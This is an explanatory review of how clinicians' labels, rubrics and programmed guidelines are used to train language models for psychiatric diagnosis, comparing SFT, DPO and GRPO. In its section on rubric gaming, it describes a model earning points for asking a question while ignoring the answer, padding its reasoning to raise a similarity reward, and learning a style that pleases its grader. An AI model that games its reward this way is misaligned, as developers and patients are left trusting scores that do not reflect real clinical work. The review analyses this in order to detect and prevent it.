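
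They used the functions to generate two kinds of questions. For a factual question, a program picks values for the patient variables and runs the function to get the right answer. They made sure the questions covered every condition in a tree and that cases with no recommended diagnosis did not dominate. This matters for a rule like the PHQ-9 algorithm, because a random sample might contain few patients who have many symptoms but no core symptom.

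In a counterfactual question, the model is given the outcome and all but one of the values, and must work out what the outcome would be if another value changed. Suppose a patient's score for loss of interest is hidden, and her other scores show problems with sleep, energy, appetite and concentration but no low mood or other symptoms. The algorithm has returned "major depression". What would it return if she slept normally? The model first has to infer that loss of interest is present, because otherwise she would have no core symptom. Without the sleep problem she then has four criteria, including a core one, so the answer is "other depression". A model that skipped the inference would count three criteria and no core symptom, and wrongly answer "not met".

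The team discarded 788 of 7,993 counterfactual cases because the change did not alter the outcome. Training only on the remaining cases could teach a model that every change in a patient's condition changes the decision. A model also needs to learn that some changes don't, such as a fall in a patient's sleep score from 3 to 2, which leaves the PHQ-9 algorithm's result the same.

Shen and colleagues trained the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open model. They began with SFT on 4,963 factual and 5,028 counterfactual questions with written reasoning, then applied GRPO to the factual questions, sampling 24 answers to each. The reward was −1 for an answer in the wrong format, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer. Training the larger model took about 49 hours on eight consumer graphics cards.

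The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks: medical exam questions (MedQA), published case reports (MedCaseReasoning), hospital records of abdominal disease (MIMIC-CDM-FI) and emergency department records (ER-Reason).

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 53.3% |
| Guideline passages retrieved into the prompt | 54.1% |
| Three worked guideline examples in the prompt | 54.1% |
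| Model writes a decision tree from retrieved guidelines | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuned on guideline text | 48.5% |
| Same SFT, then GRPO with an extra score for reasoning | 56.2% |
| MedGuideX | 58.8% |

Fine-tuning on guideline text made the model worse. It learned to continue the guidelines' wording, which is a different skill from applying them to a patient. Retrieval helped little, but the test was weak because the system matched passages by keywords, cut each of the three it retrieved to 700 characters, and used benchmark cases that had no guideline known to apply. A clinic that pastes its own protocol into the prompt would avoid these limitations.

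The full method gained 8.7 points on MedCaseReasoning, 6.9 on MedQA, and 3.6 and 3.0 on the other two benchmarks. The team also used the first two benchmarks to choose the training recipe and which version of the model to keep, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to performance on new tasks. They tested with Qwen's built-in reasoning mode switched off, which may have lowered the base model's scores. On MedCaseReasoning, training corrected 133 of the 9B base model's errors but introduced 55 new ones.

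The ablation removed or swapped parts of the training recipe to see what each contributed, and compared the results on MedQA and MedCaseReasoning. A mixture of factual and counterfactual questions worked best for SFT alone, while factual questions worked best for GRPO alone. SFT on the mixture followed by GRPO on factual questions gave the best results overall and became the final recipe.

Shen and colleagues suggest that factual questions suit GRPO because they resemble the benchmarks more closely. The counterfactual reward may also have been too strict. It gave a point only if the model inferred the hidden value the program had used. If that value was a score of 3 and the model inferred a 2, the answer received no points, even though a 2 may fit the known outcome equally well.

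One baseline in the table also rewarded the model's reasoning. It started from the same SFT model and used the same questions and answer reward, but added a score from a language model that judged whether the reasoning agreed with a retrieved guideline recommendation. It averaged 56.2%, compared with 58.8% without the extra score. Shen and colleagues conclude that executable functions give a better training signal than a judge. But the correct answers for both versions came from the functions, so the comparison shows only that adding this judge's score made the results worse, possibly because the judge sometimes retrieved the wrong recommendation.

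In MedGuideX's final recipe, the GRPO reward depends only on the format and the final answer. The guideline functions contain every condition the model should examine, but reinforcement learning never uses them to check which conditions it examined. The four benchmarks also mainly score final answers, and they supply the patient's information in advance. MedGuideX is therefore good evidence that executable guidelines can improve outcome accuracy when the record is complete, but showing that the model follows the procedure would require a benchmark of guideline adherence.

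Two physicians compared MedGuideX's explanations with those of GPT-5.0, an older OpenAI model, on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. In 40 judgements, they found MedGuideX's reasoning more complete 36 times and GPT-5.0's 3 times. They found MedGuideX more faithful to the evidence 17 times and GPT-5.0 3 times, with 20 ties. The two models were level on clarity. The physicians did not see explanations from the base model, so it is unclear how much of MedGuideX's advantage came from the training.

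### Rewarding agreement with a panel's reasons

Tziakouri and Menolascina (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning*, had more success with rewards for reasoning. They used the American College of Radiology (ACR) Appropriateness Criteria, in which expert panels rate a type of scan as "usually appropriate", "may be appropriate" or "usually not appropriate" for a given condition and explain each rating. The researchers took about 1,800 ratings for 30 conditions and reduced each explanation to a list of short factual claims. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to give a rating and its reasons, using four set-ups.

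The simplest set-up rewarded the right rating and the right format. The second added summaries of the studies that the panel had cited to the prompt. The third also had a small language model score the reasoning against the panel's claims. The fourth replaced that grader with a formula:

reward = (1 if the rating is right, otherwise 0) × (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, sⱼ)

Here gᵢ is a vector representing the meaning of the panel's claim i, sⱼ is the vector for sentence j of the model's reasoning, and N is the number of claims. The cosine is close to 1 when two sentences have similar meanings. If a panel made three claims and their cosines with the closest sentences in the model's reasoning are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is their average, 0.7. If the model's rating is wrong, the reward is 0 regardless of its reasoning.

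The table shows macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three ratings so that rare ratings count as much as common ones. The last column covers four conditions that were not in the training data, with the panel's own citations as evidence.

| Model | Test set | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rating only | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| GRPO, rating only, with evidence in the prompt | 45.6% | 40.5% |
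| GRPO, plus a grader's score for reasoning | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| GRPO, rating and similarity to the panel's reasons | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| SFT on ratings | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 47.0% | 51.7% |

Putting the evidence in the prompt raised the test score by 12 points, and rewarding the reasoning added another 6 or 7. Scoring the reasoning with the similarity formula worked about as well as using the grader, and training took less time. Reinforcement learning on the rating alone did badly. The simplest GRPO model scored 37.1% on weighted F1, which counts each rating by its frequency. A model that always answered "usually not appropriate", which made up about 64% of the ratings, would score about 50%.

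Tziakouri and Menolascina conclude that their two models with reasoning rewards outperformed SFT on new conditions, but the evidence is weak. The two models led SFT by 1 to 3 points in macro F1, while SFT had the highest weighted F1 of all six models, at 65.1%, partly because it favoured the most common rating. The SFT model was also trained on ratings without reasons, so fine-tuning it on the panel's claims as well would have made the comparison fairer.

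### A rubric for a whole psychiatric interview

The guideline and imaging models answer questions about cases that someone else has written up. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (October 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues gave a reward for a complete interview. They used GRPO to train Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, on patients simulated by another model. The psychiatric part of the training set had 48,243 scenarios, which a language model wrote and no clinician reviewed individually.

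The simulated patients volunteer some facts, reveal others only when asked directly, and withhold others until the interviewer has earned their trust. In one scenario from the test set, a 27-year-old software developer needs psychiatric clearance to return to work. He sleeps one or two hours a night without feeling tired, has grand plans for the company and trades stocks at 3 a.m. A high dose of prednisone, a steroid he began taking for asthma two weeks ago, has caused this mania, which looks like bipolar disorder. He mentions when he started the prednisone only if the interviewer acknowledges his frustration and explains the medical reason for the question.

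Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, graded each finished interview against a rubric. The reward was:

reward = 3 × clinical score − worst critical failure − worst safety failure − errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1 and covers diagnosis, management, communication, history-taking and documentation. Critical failures include inventing facts (penalty 2), recommending a dangerous treatment (3) and settling on a diagnosis too early (2). Safety failures include missing a warning sign of acute harm (2), leaving out a critical question (1.5) and underestimating a case's urgency (1.5). Errors include failing to end the interview. A penalty for length begins at 30 turns.

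This design can reward a question about an exclusion even when the patient's answer changes nothing. Suppose an interview with a clinical score of 0.8 leaves out a question about past mania that the grader treats as critical. With no other failures, its reward is 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9. Asking the question would raise the reward to at least 2.4, whether or not the patient had ever been manic.

However, the penalty is the same for one missed question as for six. GRPO compares interviews only within a group, so a penalty that every interview in the group receives cancels out of their advantages. In tests, the base model left out at least one critical question in 96.9% of simulated intakes. At that rate, all four interviews in a group of four would be penalized 88% of the time if they were independent. The clinical score would still give some credit for each extra question, but a separate penalty for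 each missed question would give the model more to learn from.

To test the agent with people, the team had 32 psychiatrists play patients from 60 scenarios. The same psychiatrist played each patient twice, once with the trained agent and once with the base model, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which was which. Both models had the same detailed instructions. Another 15 psychiatrists, also blinded, rated the transcripts and scored the trained agent higher in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%, 95% confidence interval 64% to 87%).

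| Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses, human patients | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment, human patients | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Clinical skills out of 5, human patients | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| At least one critical question omitted, 127 simulated intakes | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Urgency underestimated, 256 simulated high-risk cases | 30.5% | 12.9% |
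| Warning sign missed, 256 simulated high-risk cases | 10.9% | 6.2% |

These are large improvements from a low starting point. On the skills scale, 3 means "satisfactory". Missing any one item on a long checklist counts as an omission, which makes the omission figure sound worse than it is, but a diagnosis can depend on a single item, as the man on prednisone shows. The team designed the high-risk patients to provoke failures, so 12.9% is not an estimate of the failure rate in an ordinary clinic. Still, the agent failed to send 33 simulated patients in crisis to urgent care, most notably when they hid the crisis behind routine physical complaints. A filter that checks the model's output can block a dangerous prescription, but it can't block an omission, such as a question the model never asks.

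The agent also learned a semi-structured interview. The team did not train it on scripted instruments such as the SCID-5, the standard structured interview for DSM-5 diagnoses, so the results don't show whether it could go through the depression criteria clause by clause.

### Length and the missing comparisons

With human patients, the trained agent took a median of 60 turns and the base model took 8. The psychiatrists' score gains were only weakly correlated with the number of extra turns (0.18, confidence interval −0.09 to 0.43), which suggests that the trained agent's lead didn't come simply from raters preferring long transcripts. The agent's interviews varied enough in length to detect a link, since about a quarter had ten turns or fewer and another quarter had more than a hundred.

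Longer interviews probably helped legitimately, because an interviewer has to ask about medication to find out about prednisone. The largest gains were in taking medical histories and asking about symptoms elsewhere in the body. But far fewer than 60 turns may be enough. With simulated patients, the trained agent took a median of 16 turns on the same 60 scenarios and still far outscored the base model.

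The long interviews also show that training did not fully carry over to people. The length penalty reached its maximum at 40 turns, yet more than half of the interviews with psychiatrists went beyond that, and one lasted 165 turns. Many real patients would give up before the sixtieth question. The human interviews used a different interface and had no turn limit, so either the patients or the software could have caused the extra length.

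The study does not show whether the base model needed training to ask more questions. A program that kept the interview open until the model had covered a checklist might produce many of the same gains. The researchers recommend such a checklist as a safeguard for the trained agent but did not test the base model with one.

They did not run an SFT arm either. They compared the trained agent only with the same model before training, and they list fine-tuning on the rubric without interaction as a comparison for future work. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning improved on a detailed prompt, but not whether SFT on a few thousand good interviews would have done as well.

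### How a model can game a rubric

A model games a rubric when it earns points without doing what they are meant to reward. If an item says "asks about sleep", a model can earn the point by asking "How have you been sleeping?" and ignoring the reply. Such an item gets a low mark under the DeepMind team's guide for reviewers. A good item specifies the information the interviewer must obtain, such as that the patient sleeps one or two hours a night and feels fully rested.

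A model can also game a reward computed by a formula. In the imaging study, the similarity reward takes the best match for each of the panel's claims, so an extra sentence can raise the score but never lower it. A model could learn to list every reason it can generate. "MRI is useful here" and "MRI is not useful here" may also have similar vectors, and Tziakouri and Menolascina acknowledge that their methods may overlook logical errors.

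The risk was higher in the psychiatric study because models from one family played every part. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, acted as patients and graded the interviews, and the agent was itself a Gemini model. It could have learned to write in a style that Gemini 3.1 Pro likes. The researchers checked for this in several ways:

- A different judge: when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna graded the 127 simulated intakes, the trained agent's lead shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. About 60% of the gain remained.
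- Psychiatrists: on the 60 pairs of interviews with human patients, the Gemini grader preferred the trained agent 55 times and the psychiatrists did so 46 times.
- Length: the grader's score gains had a correlation of 0.41 with extra turns, compared with 0.18 for the psychiatrists, so the grader may have had more of a taste for long interviews.
- Weights: giving the five parts of the rubric equal weight made little difference to the agent's lead.

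The psychiatrists' ratings are the best evidence that the improvement is real, since they were not used in the reward. But the grader preferred the trained agent in all 14 pairs where the psychiatrists did not. A developer who relied on the grader would have seen that training helped on average but would have missed the cases where it did no good or made the interview worse.

Communication shows the clearest signs of over-optimisation. Its score rose the most in simulation, from 0.32 to 0.83. Psychiatrists who read the human interviews also saw better communication overall, but their ratings for building a relationship with the patient rose by only 0.2 points out of 5, which could be chance. The agent's communication scores with simulated patients barely correlated with its scores on the same scenarios with human patients (0.09). The agent seems to have learned some habits that work on the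 simulator and the grader but matter less to people.

None of these checks directly tests whether the grader can be fooled. Two language models may share the same biases, and only one psychiatrist rated each transcript. A direct test would take interviews that miss a critical fact, add sentences that repeat the rubric's wording without obtaining the fact, and check whether the score rises. Developers could run this test before training starts, when a badly worded rubric item is still easy to fix.

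## What clinicians must write, compare or check

For SFT, clinicians must write or correct a complete answer to each case. For RLHF and DPO, they only choose between two answers, but developers usually need both kinds of data because preference training starts from an SFT model. For computed rewards, clinicians check the rules or write the rubrics before training, instead of writing or comparing answers during it. Any error they miss affects every case scored with that rule or rubric.

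### A budget for 2,000 cases

Suppose a clinic wants to fine-tune a model on 2,000 written psychiatric cases. If a clinician takes 10 minutes per case to write the findings, rationale and diagnosis, writing the supervised fine-tuning data takes about 333 hours. If two raters then each spend 2 minutes per case comparing two of the model's answers, labeling the preference pairs takes about another 133 hours.

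These times are assumptions, but researchers have timed similar work. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), annotators took 5 to 10 minutes to rate ten replies to a conversation on seven attributes, so 2 minutes is a reasonable estimate for comparing two short replies. Whole interviews take longer. In *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people with a background in psychology or psychiatry took an average of 21 minutes to rate four simulated intake interviews and two short excerpts. At about 5 minutes per interview, comparing two would take about 10 minutes.

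The 10 minutes for a written answer falls between the times measured for two other tasks. In *MedPAIR* (2025), physician trainees took 3.3 minutes to answer an exam question and mark the relevant sentences in the case. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians spent 919 hours writing scoring rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric.

| Work | Minutes | Hours |
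|---|---|---|
| Write 2,000 answers | 10 (assumed) | 333 |
| Compare 2,000 pairs of written answers, two raters | 2 per rater (assumed) | 133 |
| Compare 2,000 pairs of full interviews, two raters | 10 per rater (estimated from measured ratings) | 667 |
| Write a separate rubric for each of 2,000 cases | 17.7 (measured) | 590 |
| Check one programmed rule on 60 borderline cases | 3.3 (measured on exam questions) | 3 |

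Clinicians who annotated *ClinicalMC* (2026) earned $50 to $100 an hour. At those rates, the 467 hours for written answers and short comparisons would cost between $23,000 and $47,000. Comparisons are cheap only when the answers are short. Comparing full interviews would take twice as long as writing the SFT answers.

Quick overall judgements can also be unfair to short answers. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when annotators rated each answer as a whole and 0.99 when they rated it sentence by sentence. The physicians wrote less than the models did, and the researchers suspect that annotators mistook brevity for error. Clinicians who compare two assessments should therefore mark each criterion before they choose, even though this takes more time.

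### Checking rules and rubrics

A programmed rule requires by far the least clinician work of any item in the table because the work does not grow with the number of cases. For the PHQ-9 function, a clinician could check forms on which both core items score 1, exactly four criteria are present, or item 9 alone decides the result. The function can then label any number of forms, but interviews still need a rubric.

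Shah and colleagues show how developers can test a rubric before relying on it. Most of the team works for or with Canvas Medical, whose software writes clinical notes from recorded appointments. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes and then wrote a rubric. A language model used the rubric to score each of these two notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

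Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The team used 1,646 of these, two for each of 823 cases. If the 919 hours cover all of this work, each rubric in the final set took about 33 minutes, nearly twice the quoted figure.

A rubric that passes can separate a good note from a bad one, but it may not be able to rank notes of similar quality. In the later experiments, when two clinicians' rubrics for the same case were used to rank ten notes, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.38 to 0.43. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means the two rubrics order 70% of note pairs the same way.

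Rubrics written by a language model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics slightly better (0.42 to 0.46) than the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, and they cost $0.02 each instead of $29.50. But in the earlier experiments, the clinicians had agreed more with each other than with the model. In the later ones, most notes scored so highly that there was little difference between them to rank, which lowers everyone's agreement. The rubrics also assessed whether a note recorded the conversation accurately, which is easier to judge from a transcript than whether the clinician should have asked something else. For a diagnostic interview, developers could add a stricter test by deleting the question about mania from a good transcript and checking that the score falls.

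### When annotators agree on the wrong label

Agreement between annotators can be misleading, as it is in PRIMATE, the dataset of 2,003 Reddit posts behind DiagnosticLlama. Five crowd workers labelled the posts for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. Their kappa was 0.67 at first and 0.85 after mental health professionals became involved, which would normally count as good agreement.

Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, checked the labels for loss of interest or pleasure. One of the researchers, a practising clinical psychology intern, read 170 posts and labelled each in three ways. "Mentioned" meant that the post referred to the symptom without indicating its duration or intensity. "Answerable" meant that it contained clear evidence, for example that the writer no longer enjoyed browsing the internet for hours. "Writer's symptoms"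 recorded whether the post was about the writer or someone else.

| PRIMATE's labels compared with the new ones | "Mentioned" | "Answerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 27% | 9% |
| Recall | 58% | 58% |

Most of the errors were false positives. Only 9% of the posts labeled in PRIMATE as showing loss of interest contained clear evidence of it, and many of the others described something closer to inner tension. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer described someone else's symptom.

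The new labels come from one professional, so nobody knows how well a second would agree with them. The researchers also chose posts on which a small model, DistilBERT, had made at least one error, which could exaggerate the problem. But such posts made up 170 of the 200 in the validation set, so the selection probably had little effect.

Loss of interest is a core symptom, so a false positive can change the diagnosis. For the patient who scored 12 on the PHQ-9, it would change the algorithm's result from "not met" to "other depression". A test set labelled the same way won't reveal the mistake. DistilBERT's F1 score for loss of interest was 0.58 against PRIMATE's labels and 0.18 against the "answerable" labels.

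A label can also be accurate but have no support in the text. DAIC-WOZ contains 189 interviews in which a person controls a virtual interviewer, each paired with the participant's score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the suicide item. *Evaluating Lexicon Incorporation for Depression Symptom Estimation* (Milintsevich, Dias and Sirts, 2024) points out that these scores come from the participant's questionnaire, not the conversation. A participant may have reported poor appetite on the form and never mentioned food in the interview. SFT on that example would train the model to report a symptom without evidence. Clinicians can prevent this by marking the passage that supports each finding and by keeping "not asked" and "absent" as separate labels.

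### How often a second clinician repeats the diagnosis

Trained clinicians often disagree too. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), two clinicians interviewed each patient at different times, using their usual methods and without knowing earlier diagnoses, then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria. The trials ran at eleven academic centres, seven of them for adults, and included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms.

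Kappa is hard to interpret alone, so the last column converts it into the chance that a second clinician repeats the first one's diagnosis. If both clinicians give the diagnosis to the same share P of patients, that chance is P + kappa × (1 − P). For P, the column uses the average share across the sites.

| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% confidence interval) | Patients with the diagnosis | Chance that the second clinician repeats it |
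|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 30% | 50% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | 20% | 36% |
| PTSD | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 44% | 82% |

The anxiety figure comes from one site. Kappa for depression ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites, so one unusual clinic does not explain the low average.

Disagreement between clinicians limits what a diagnostic label can mean. If the first clinician's diagnosis of depression is the reference answer, the second clinician's outcome accuracy is about 70%. A model that never diagnosed depression would also score 70%. A model that scored 90% might therefore have learned the first clinician's habits as well as the criteria.

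Some of the disagreement comes from the patients, who may describe their symptoms differently the second time, and some from the clinicians' questions. A fixed set of questions seems to help. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, a standardised interview had a kappa of 0.77 for major depression (confidence interval 0.60 to 0.95) and 0.71 for generalized anxiety (0.47 to 0.95). These estimates are imprecise because the study had only 60 participants. It also assessed lifetime diagnoses in a different group of people, so the format can't explain all of the difference from the field trials.

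Developers who copy diagnoses from routine records will probably get labels closer to those from the field trials. Structured interviews with a recorded finding for every criterion cost more, but clinicians can then see whether they disagree about a symptom, an exclusion or the final judgement.

### What disagreement does to training

Suppose 70% of clinicians would write that a patient meets the criteria and 30% would write that she doesn't. The SFT loss on the verdict is lowest when the model gives the two verdicts those same probabilities. If the model samples its answers, it will give different verdicts on identical cases, and if it always writes the more probable verdict, it will write that she meets the criteria every time. In both cases, a clinician who reads only one answer can't tell from it that clinicians disagree.

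For preference pairs, the effect depends on how often raters pick the better answer. If two raters are right with the same probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree on 80% of pairs, each is right about 89% of the time. In the counselling experiment with online and offline pairs, the therapists agreed 87% of the time, which would make each of them right 93% of the time. When a share a of the pairs have the correct label, the average loss at margin m is:

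−a log σ(m) − (1 − a) log σ(−m)

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) discusses a loss of this form for pairs whose labels may be reversed. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = a, so the best margin m is log(a / (1 − a)), or about 2.1 for raters who are right 89% of the time. At that margin, the DPO gradient gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of 0.11 and a reversed pair a weight of 0.89. Correct pairs outnumber reversed ones by about eight to one, so their effects cancel. If every label were correct, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and asking about mania could become a firm rule.

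When the margin is limited, other preferences can outweigh asking about mania, which adds 2.1 to the reward. A 70% preference for warmth adds 0.85, so three separate preferences of that strength, perhaps for warmth, reassurance and detail, would add 2.5.

A DPO model can strongly favour the chosen text even when its margin is limited. With β at 0.1, a margin of 2.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen text over the rejected one by roughly a billion. A large model that trains on the same pairs many times may also memorise the reversed ones, so its margins never settle at the average.

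Several methods are designed to reduce the damage from unreliable preference labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the share of raters who preferred an answer, so a 55-to-45 split has much less influence than a 95-to-5 split. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training whether each pair has the right label, a reversed label or no real winner. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each pair.

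These corrections work best when errors are random, but psychiatrists may disagree systematically. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 model replies on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their ratings differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a 5-point scale. Each psychiatrist had a coherent clinical philosophy, so averaging their ratings would train the model on a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse. Hiring more raters wouldn't resolve the dispute.

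Errors that both raters make are even harder to detect. If neither rater notices that a question about mania is missing, they agree perfectly, and the formula that estimates accuracy from agreement gives each of them an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Random errors in a computed reward slow reinforcement learning but do not reverse its direction. Suppose a grader misjudges whether the model asked about mania in a random 11% of interviews. Asking then gets an average reward of 0.89 and not asking gets 0.11, so the model still does best by always asking. A consistent error, such as accepting any sentence that contains the word "mania", trains the model to exploit the error. Clinicians who disagree about a criterion also have to choose one interpretation when they write the rule, because the program will apply it to every patient.

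### Ways to save clinicians' time

Developers can use a model to simulate patients. Zhang and colleagues used DAIC-WOZ interviews to generate 377 psychiatric intake sessions, each with a patient profile, questionnaires, an interview and a diagnostic summary. Some of the simulated patients conceal or exaggerate symptoms. These cases are valuable because few datasets include dishonest answers and because each patient's true profile is known.

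But DAIC-WOZ supplied scores only for depression. A language model that the team had validated on depression severity assigned the labels for anxiety and PTSD. About 30% of the sessions have one of those two diagnoses. Only 4.2% of the sessions, or about 16, are high in severity, so a model trained on this dataset would have few examples of the patients for whom errors are most dangerous. Clinicians can correct such gaps if they control the cases. For *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians write the patient's persona and the clinical requirements with a model's help, watch simulated encounters, and revise each case before approving it.

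Models can also draft the rationales, which saves typing, but the clinician still has to read the case closely enough to spot mistakes in the draft. Specialists rejected about three in ten of the model-written RuleAlign dialogues they reviewed. For *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a set of radiology cases, GPT-5.2 drafted a template for each case and physicians corrected it. Errors in the drafts were common enough that the team advises treating the final templates as the physicians' work. The team also left 20 of the 211 cases out of its experiments because disagreements about them remained after a senior physician's review.

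Checking a sample takes less clinician time but can miss rare errors. Two clinicians reviewed a random 30% of the ClinicalMC cases. If three cases in a set of 2,000 contained the same dangerous mistake, a 30% sample would miss all three about a third of the time. Developers could use a sample to estimate the overall error rate and have clinicians read every case that involves suicide risk, mania or a medical cause.

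The method of building preference pairs that takes the least work is to use a clinician's answer as the chosen one and a weaker model's answer as the rejected one. Nobody has to compare the answers, but the model being trained may learn to tell the two sources apart by style. The weaker model will also sometimes write the better answer, so some pairs will have reversed labels. Before training, two clinicians could each compare the same 200 pairs without knowing who wrote which answer. At 2 minutes per comparison, this would take about 13 hours of clinician time in total.

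*MentalHospital* trained models to grade psychiatric encounters from 1 to 5 on qualities such as diagnostic rigour. To save clinicians' time, it asked them only about uncertain items. Twenty language models worked through 200 cases three times each, producing 12,000 encounters, and five other models graded each part of an encounter. When enough of the five gave the same score, their written gradings became SFT examples, 45,236 in all. When they disagreed, a clinician chose the best grading. Gradings with the same score as the clinician's choice became chosen answers, and the rest became rejected answers.

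One clinician's decision can therefore supply several pairs. If two of the five gradings share the score the clinician chose, they can form six pairs with the other three, and a mistaken choice would reverse all six.

| Training stage | Exact agreement with experts | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen3-8B) | 36% | 0.76 |
| After SFT on the models' consensus | 64% | 0.88 |
| After DPO on the clinicians' choices | 79% | 0.94 |

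Weighted kappa penalises large differences in score more than small ones. The clinicians' choices seem to have been worth the effort, since 3,823 pairs raised exact agreement by another 15 points. However, the test included only items that three experts had scored identically, so it provides little evidence about the disputed cases that clinicians had settled in the training data.

The main risk is that all five graders make the same mistake, because the items they agree on go into the SFT data without a clinician seeing them. A random check of these items would help. If clinicians examined 200 and found no errors, the true error rate among all the agreed items would probably be below 1.5%.

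### Privacy limits on clinical records

Real interviews would avoid some of the problems with synthetic ones, but developers can rarely get them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the US health privacy law, HIPAA, restrict the use and sharing of patient data. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes these restrictions and lists 89 clinical datasets, of which only 22 are public. Most of those 22 contain brain scans or recordings of brain activity, and only five include text.

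Hospitals can use their own records if they remove identifying details first. The MentalHospital cases came from 1,193 records at six medical centres. A model running on the hospitals' own computers removed or generalised names, places and dates, and psychiatrists reviewed the results. An audit counted 623 specific dates, 375 detailed locations and 525 organisations that the process had to hide.

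Deleting all dates could make some diagnostic criteria impossible to check, such as whether low mood lasted two weeks or whether a manic episode began after a new prescription. The team replaced exact dates with relative times, which preserve the order and duration of symptoms.

Privacy rules also limit the ways to reduce clinicians' work. A hospital that can't send transcripts to an outside company has to use a local model to draft rationales, and its clinicians may need to correct more errors. The fine-tuned weights need protection as well, because a model can memorise passages from its training data. The MentalHospital team plans to release its graders' weights but not their training data, so other researchers won't be able to inspect the labels the graders learned from.

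## What controlled comparisons of the methods found

Nearly every project starts with SFT, so the practical question is how much a second training stage adds. A clean test would train copies of one model with SFT, DPO and RLHF on the same patients and diagnostic criteria, then measure outcome accuracy and procedure adherence. Searches of preprints and the medical literature found no such experiment. The closest experiments use GRPO in place of RLHF, or published cases and treatment records in place of diagnostic criteria, and most leave out at least one method.

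### DPO after SFT

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of DPO. The team fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B with SFT, picked the version that did best on a development set, and trained it further with DPO on the same cases. The tasks were to recognise urinary infections, answer open-ended medical exam questions, sort patients' messages by who should reply and how urgently, and summarise discharge notes.

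| Task and measure | Model | Base | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | Llama3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Exam questions (accuracy) | Llama3 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Physician or assistant (F1) | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgent or not (F1) | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
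| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Summaries (1 to 5) | Llama3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

The paper's abstract gives Mistral's score for choosing who should reply as 0.52 after SFT, but the results section gives 0.58. The lower figure is more plausible because the statistical test showed no change from the base model's 0.49. If the higher figure is right, DPO added 8 points instead of 14.

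Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for tasks with clear rules and that DPO helps with more complex ones. They suggest that SFT strengthens associations between words, while DPO gives the model a deeper understanding by also training it on wrong answers.

The message-sorting results don't fit this explanation, because DPO improved three of the four scores even though the rejected labels added no information. Each decision has only two possible labels, so if "urgent" is correct, "not urgent" must be wrong.

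The losses suggest another reason. Let z be the log of the odds that the model gives the right label over the wrong one, and z_ref the same quantity for the SFT model. If the model gives almost all its probability to the two labels, then:

SFT loss = −log σ(z)

DPO loss = −log σ( β (z − z_ref) )

Both losses depend on the same label, but SFT almost stops adjusting the model once the model is confident. The weight on the SFT gradient falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.007 at z = 5. The DPO weight starts at 0.5 for every message, including those that the SFT model already sorts correctly, and with β at 0.1 it is still 0.38 after z has risen by 5. DPO's continued training on these messages could make the model more reliable or make it overfit, which would be consistent with the mixed results on urgency.

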